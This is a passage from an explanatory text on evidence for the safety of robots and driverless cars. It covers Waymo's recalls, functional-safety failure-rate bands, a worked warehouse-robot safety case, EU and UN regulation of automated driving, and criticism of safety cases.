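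That reply is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a penalty. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be the number of stopped school buses that the cars met after March and the share they passed illegally. Waymo could calculate this from its own recordings, though it would have to check them with something other than the software that made the mistakes.

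The third recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), involved cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross and slowed down but did not stop. Again, the detector worked but the response was inadequate. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by April 20, 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). But CBS News reports that in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. CBS News doesn't specify whether these were the faster roads covered by the recall, so this is weaker evidence of a failed fix than the freeway and school-bus cases.

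Together, the recalls suggest that a software fix may not prevent similar failures. Engineers usually have recordings of the events that prompted the fix, and can replay them until the new software handles every one correctly. But the next closure will have different cones, another layout or a police car in place of a sign. Closed lanes, traffic breaks and school buses all require a driver to recognise that a temporary instruction overrides the usual rules. People can often do this even when the signal is new to them. There is little sign in Waymo's record that fixing the response to one kind of instruction improves the response to others, or even to every example of the same kind.

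Before releasing a fix, a company can test whether it works in situations that were not used to develop it. It could develop the software using only some of the recorded situations, such as lane closures with cones, and then test it on closures marked by barriers or police cars. Success on these new situations would be evidence that the fix works for the whole class, while success on the recordings that prompted the fix shows only that the software can handle those events. When a danger is too urgent to wait for such evidence, restricting where the robot operates is more dependable, because a car that stays off freeways will not drive into a freeway construction zone even if its detector is poor.

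### Humanoid mishaps in 2026

There are no comparable timelines for humanoid robots. Two mishaps became widely known in 2026. One robot danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint's report doesn't specify whether anyone was controlling either robot remotely. If an operator or a stored dance routine moved the leg that hit the child, the accident isn't evidence of how well a monitor detects errors in a learned policy. It would still count against the robot's other safeguards, because a presence sensor with its own connection to the motors should stop a kick whatever produced the command.

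Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by these robots. That is weak evidence of safety, because there are still few of the robots and some still work behind barriers.

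## What standards and regulators require as evidence

Standards and regulators require evidence before a robot enters service, because an accident investigation comes too late for anyone the robot has hurt. For a light beam that stops a robot arm, the evidence is a calculated failure rate, whereas a learned driving system needs a written argument that someone has to judge.

### Failure rates for a protective stop

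A safety function is a task such as stopping a robot arm when somebody breaks a light beam. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed, for example because a relay's contacts have welded together. If the contacts instead fail to close, the robot stops unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure. Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the rate of dangerous failures below a stated limit.

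IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines limits for four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, defines them for five performance levels (PL). The table gives the band for each level for safety functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
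| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | – | 1.1 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – | SIL 4 | 11,400 years |

The figures in years assume one machine running continuously. A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year at the highest failure rate PL d allows would together have four dangerous failures a year. Most would probably injure nobody, since a person would also have to get in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

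Engineers calculate such a figure from the failure rates of the parts rather than by running a stop circuit for a million hours. Suppose that either of two relays can cut the power to a robot's motors, and that each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The controller tests both every 24 hours and keeps the robot stopped if it finds a fault. Independent failures would disable both relays on the same day at a rate of about (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But an overheated cabinet could weld both relays shut at once. If 2% of dangerous failures affect both relays, they contribute 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is about 80 times the rate from independent failures, so the common cause determines the result, as it did for two monitors that share a camera. It puts the circuit in the PL d band.

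ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets the level that each safety function needs. The 2011 edition required PL d for all safety functions, with a design in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition specifies a level for each function separately, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2 by default, as does the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. An emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1 because it backs up the protective stop, which has to work every time someone enters the robot's work area.

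A designer may depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. The standard also limits the force and pressure of contact for robots that work without fences and may touch people. In September 2026 the European Commission recognised the new edition, so the EU presumes that a robot built to it meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers.

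### Why a learned detector does not fit the bands

Relays wear out at a roughly constant rate under the conditions their maker specified. Ordinary software does not wear out, and any mistakes in it are there from the start, so the standards require strict development methods instead of a failure rate for the code. Engineers write a specification, review the program against it and test every branch. This works well for a few hundred lines of code that compare a distance with a limit.

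A learned person detector has no such specification, because nobody can write down what every person looks like in pixels. It fails on certain images, so its failure rate depends on where the robot works as much as on the detector. A second copy fails on the same images, so duplication, which helped so much with the relays, achieves nothing. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise finds the car industry's functional-safety standards insufficient for highly automated driving, where safety depends on the probabilistic behaviour of learned components.

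The required failure rates are also far lower than anyone can demonstrate for a learned detector. Suppose 20 people cross the robot's path every hour and the detector misses one in 10,000 of them. That is 0.002 misses per hour, or 2,000 times the PL d limit. To meet the limit, the detector could miss at most one person in 20 million, and confirming that by trial would take the 3 million hours calculated earlier.

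Makers therefore usually keep the safety function separate from the AI. On a wheeled robot, a safety-rated laser scanner can send its signal to a small verified controller that applies the brakes. The learned policy drives the robot but has no connection through which it could cancel a stop. The scanner stops the robot for anything that enters its field, so it doesn't have to recognise people. This simplicity makes it possible to certify, but it also makes it crude, since a stray box halts the robot and a scanner that sweeps a single plane at shin height cannot detect a hand under a kettle. Certified safeguards have strong evidence behind them but cover only a few dangers. The rest are left to learned monitors, for which the evidence is much weaker.

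Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the maker of a safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" can't approve it alone, even by following a recognised standard. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, has to take part. The same applies to a learned safety system built into a machine. The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, and software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

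The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a component that keeps learning during use. It is debatable whether it also covers a detector that its maker trains and then freezes before sale. If it doesn't, frozen detectors could be exempt from the stricter assessment, even though unfamiliar images are just as much of a problem for them.

### A safety case for a warehouse robot

When a failure rate can't cover the whole system, the usual alternative is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known model for autonomous machines is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (2020) introduced for vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to UL, the safety case must cover the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety, and the maker must keep a log of hazards.

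Here is a small safety case for the robot in the earlier stopping example, which drives at 1.5 metres per second and needs a gap of 2.4 metres to stop before it reaches someone walking towards it. The main claim is that, in a particular warehouse, the robot will stop before it touches anyone who walks into its path. Four smaller claims support this claim.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
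| The scanner detects a person 3 metres away | The robot needs 2.4 metres, so there is some margin | Tests with dark, leg-sized cylinders at every angle |
| The robot stops as quickly as the calculation assumes | The brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and slow it at 2 m/s² or more | Measured stops with the heaviest load and worn tyres |
| The learned policy cannot cancel a stop | The stop signal bypasses the policy's computer | Wiring diagrams, and tests in which the policy demands full speed during a stop |
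| The stop meets PL d | The failure rates of the scanner, controller and brakes add up to less than 10⁻⁶ per hour | Suppliers' figures of 3, 1 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The whole chain falls within the PL d band by a small margin. Each part meets PL d, and their dangerous failure rates add up to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but adding a part with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would push the total above the band's limit of 10⁻⁶.

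A reviewer might object that someone could step out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead of the robot. The main claim would then be false, even though all four claims in the table would still be true. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The team can answer it by making the robot slow down wherever its view is short, as calculated earlier. This answer needs its own row in the table, with evidence that the robot slows down.

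The reviewer might then ask about a wet floor that halves the braking. The robot would need 4.1 metres, but the scanner covers only 3. The team could keep the robot off wet floors or limit it to 1.1 metres per second there. A third objection might be that a worker lying on the floor to fix a shelf may be below the scanner's plane. The team would have to add a second sensor or narrow the claim by banning such work while the robot is running.

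Someone had to think of these defeaters, since none came from the evidence in the table, and no test result can show that the list is complete. UL 4600 helps by providing long lists of prompts about things that teams tend to forget. But UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

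### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving, and the safety case is central to them. The rules were issued as two parallel texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty, under which authorities in places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea approve a type of vehicle before its sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this second text is a template, with no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

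Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet either. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and free of unreasonable risk. They contain requirements such as that its driving "shall not cause a collision" but no numerical limits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The evidence comes from four sources instead:

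1. The maker must run a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. Auditors inspect it periodically.
2. The maker must write a safety case for the driving system and the conditions it is meant for, such as types of road, weather and speed.
3. The maker must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and must show that its simulator is credible.
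4. After release, the maker must monitor its vehicles, report serious events and store data that investigators can retrieve.

An amendment proposed in June 2026 would have makers document each simulator's limits. Monitoring after release matters because a safety case written beforehand may rest on assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

Regulators are also looking for measures that warn of danger before injuries occur. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that catalogues vehicle rules, reports tests of two such measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for time to collision. These results support tracking such measures, but they came from human drivers, and a driverless car that keeps a perfect distance from the vehicle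 ahead can still drive into a closed lane.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator NHTSA mostly steps in after a defect appears. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the proposed global regulation in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*. In July, it began a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

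States also have their own powers. Under rules adopted in April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict part of a fleet's operation, such as the number of cars or the roads and weather they drive in, without suspending the whole permit. The order that kept Waymo's driverless cars off freeways was this kind of restriction. Such powers let a regulator respond to a failure in one setting while the cars keep operating where their record is good.

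### Fallbacks and alerts under the UN rules

The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for a safe state. They distinguish driving features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that don't. With a fallback user, the car must continuously check that this person is awake and correctly seated. If the person doesn't respond to a request, the car must reach a safe state by itself, according to AutoCrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*. This requirement is sound because busy people responded slowly to unreliable alarms in experiments.

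The draft global text also required a car to stay where it is after a collision until a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. That rule would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that the rule seems to assume such agents are always nearby. The Cruise crash is still a strong reason for a car to wait, even when no agent is nearby.

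The texts are less definite about where a car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which the car should be stationary with its parking brake on, for example in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Makers must report when a car needed to reach a safe state and failed to. But the engineering organisation SAE pointed out that they need not report when a car reaches one in an unsafe place, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. Under that reporting rule, the Waymo that stopped on light-rail tracks in San Diego could count as a successful fallback. A working group has agreed to look further at stopping places that contribute to a collision.

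The evidence required for fallbacks is also vague. Makers have to show that they have tested the fallback sufficiently. In April 2026, a proposal dropped the guidance's references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). It instead encourages makers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. Variety matters, but even a varied test can't rule out a high failure rate if it includes only a few people. The UN forum may adopt the final guidance in March 2027.

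In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for how automated cars ask the user to take over. The request would combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and would get stronger or more frequent if the user didn't respond. The car would also suspend any entertainment allowed only while it drives itself. If time ran out, it would abandon the handover and stop safely. These proposals should help with inattentive users, but because of the cry-wolf effect, they would work better alongside a limit on needless requests.

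A British paper from the same round raises the possibility of rules for cars that do not receive expected remote support, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power failure. Japan asked how the rules should treat systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. With such a model, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause, so they might not be able to produce a timeline like the one from the Uber crash.

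### The missing standard for balancing robots

The UN rules apply to road vehicles, and ISO 10218 was developed around arms that stay upright without power. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that would become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment on the text, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reported that Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE's humanoid study group, expected in September 2025 that work on humanoid standards would take another 18 to 36 months. That would mean finishing between March 2027 and September 2028, so the first customers may get Agility's Digit 5 before the standard exists.

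The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't apply to household humanoids or to robots whose movement an operator controls entirely. A second part will cover fitting the robots into a workplace.

The usual solution, keeping the safety function separate from the AI, also works less well for humanoids. A certified scanner and controller can trigger a stop, but carrying it out may depend on the learned balance controller, whose failure rate nobody can credibly estimate. Of the makers' solutions so far, only keeping people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them is easy to justify with current evidence.

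### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that a fixed list of tests covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and that nobody can write a full list for a robot with a learned policy. A safety case can grow as people discover new hazards. It can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as a calculated failure rate for the brakes and trial results for the person detector, and show where each piece fits in the argument. In the warehouse example, the reviewer could see exactly which assumption a wet floor would break.

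Critics reply that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, made this argument about confirmation bias in 2011 and recommended that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe instead. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

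The maker also chooses most of the evidence. In comments on the UN text, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked for mileage data along with crash reports, because the insurance institute had lacked mileage data for companies other than Waymo.

The carmakers' alliance supports safety cases but opposes making approval a condition of release in the United States. It wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff as reviewers, and it says no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth described in the UN text. If that is right, approval under Regulation No. 185 will at first be weaker evidence than it sounds. But a shortage of competent assessors is a reason to train more, and it doesn't make a carmaker's own judgement more reliable.

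The alliance and Consumer Reports agree that "competent and careful human driver" is not a measurable standard. One maker could claim to meet it by comparing its cars with average drivers, and another by comparing its cars with a simulated driver who is always attentive. The choice of benchmark can matter a great deal, as it did in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

It is hard to tell from accident rates whether safety cases work, because industries that use them differ from other industries in many ways. Independent review isn't enough by itself, as the Nimrod case shows. The aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. Review is worth more when the reviewer can run a test that the system might fail, such as the dummy test that might have exposed Cruise's defect. The UN's global text allows countries to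 run such tests themselves but doesn't require it.
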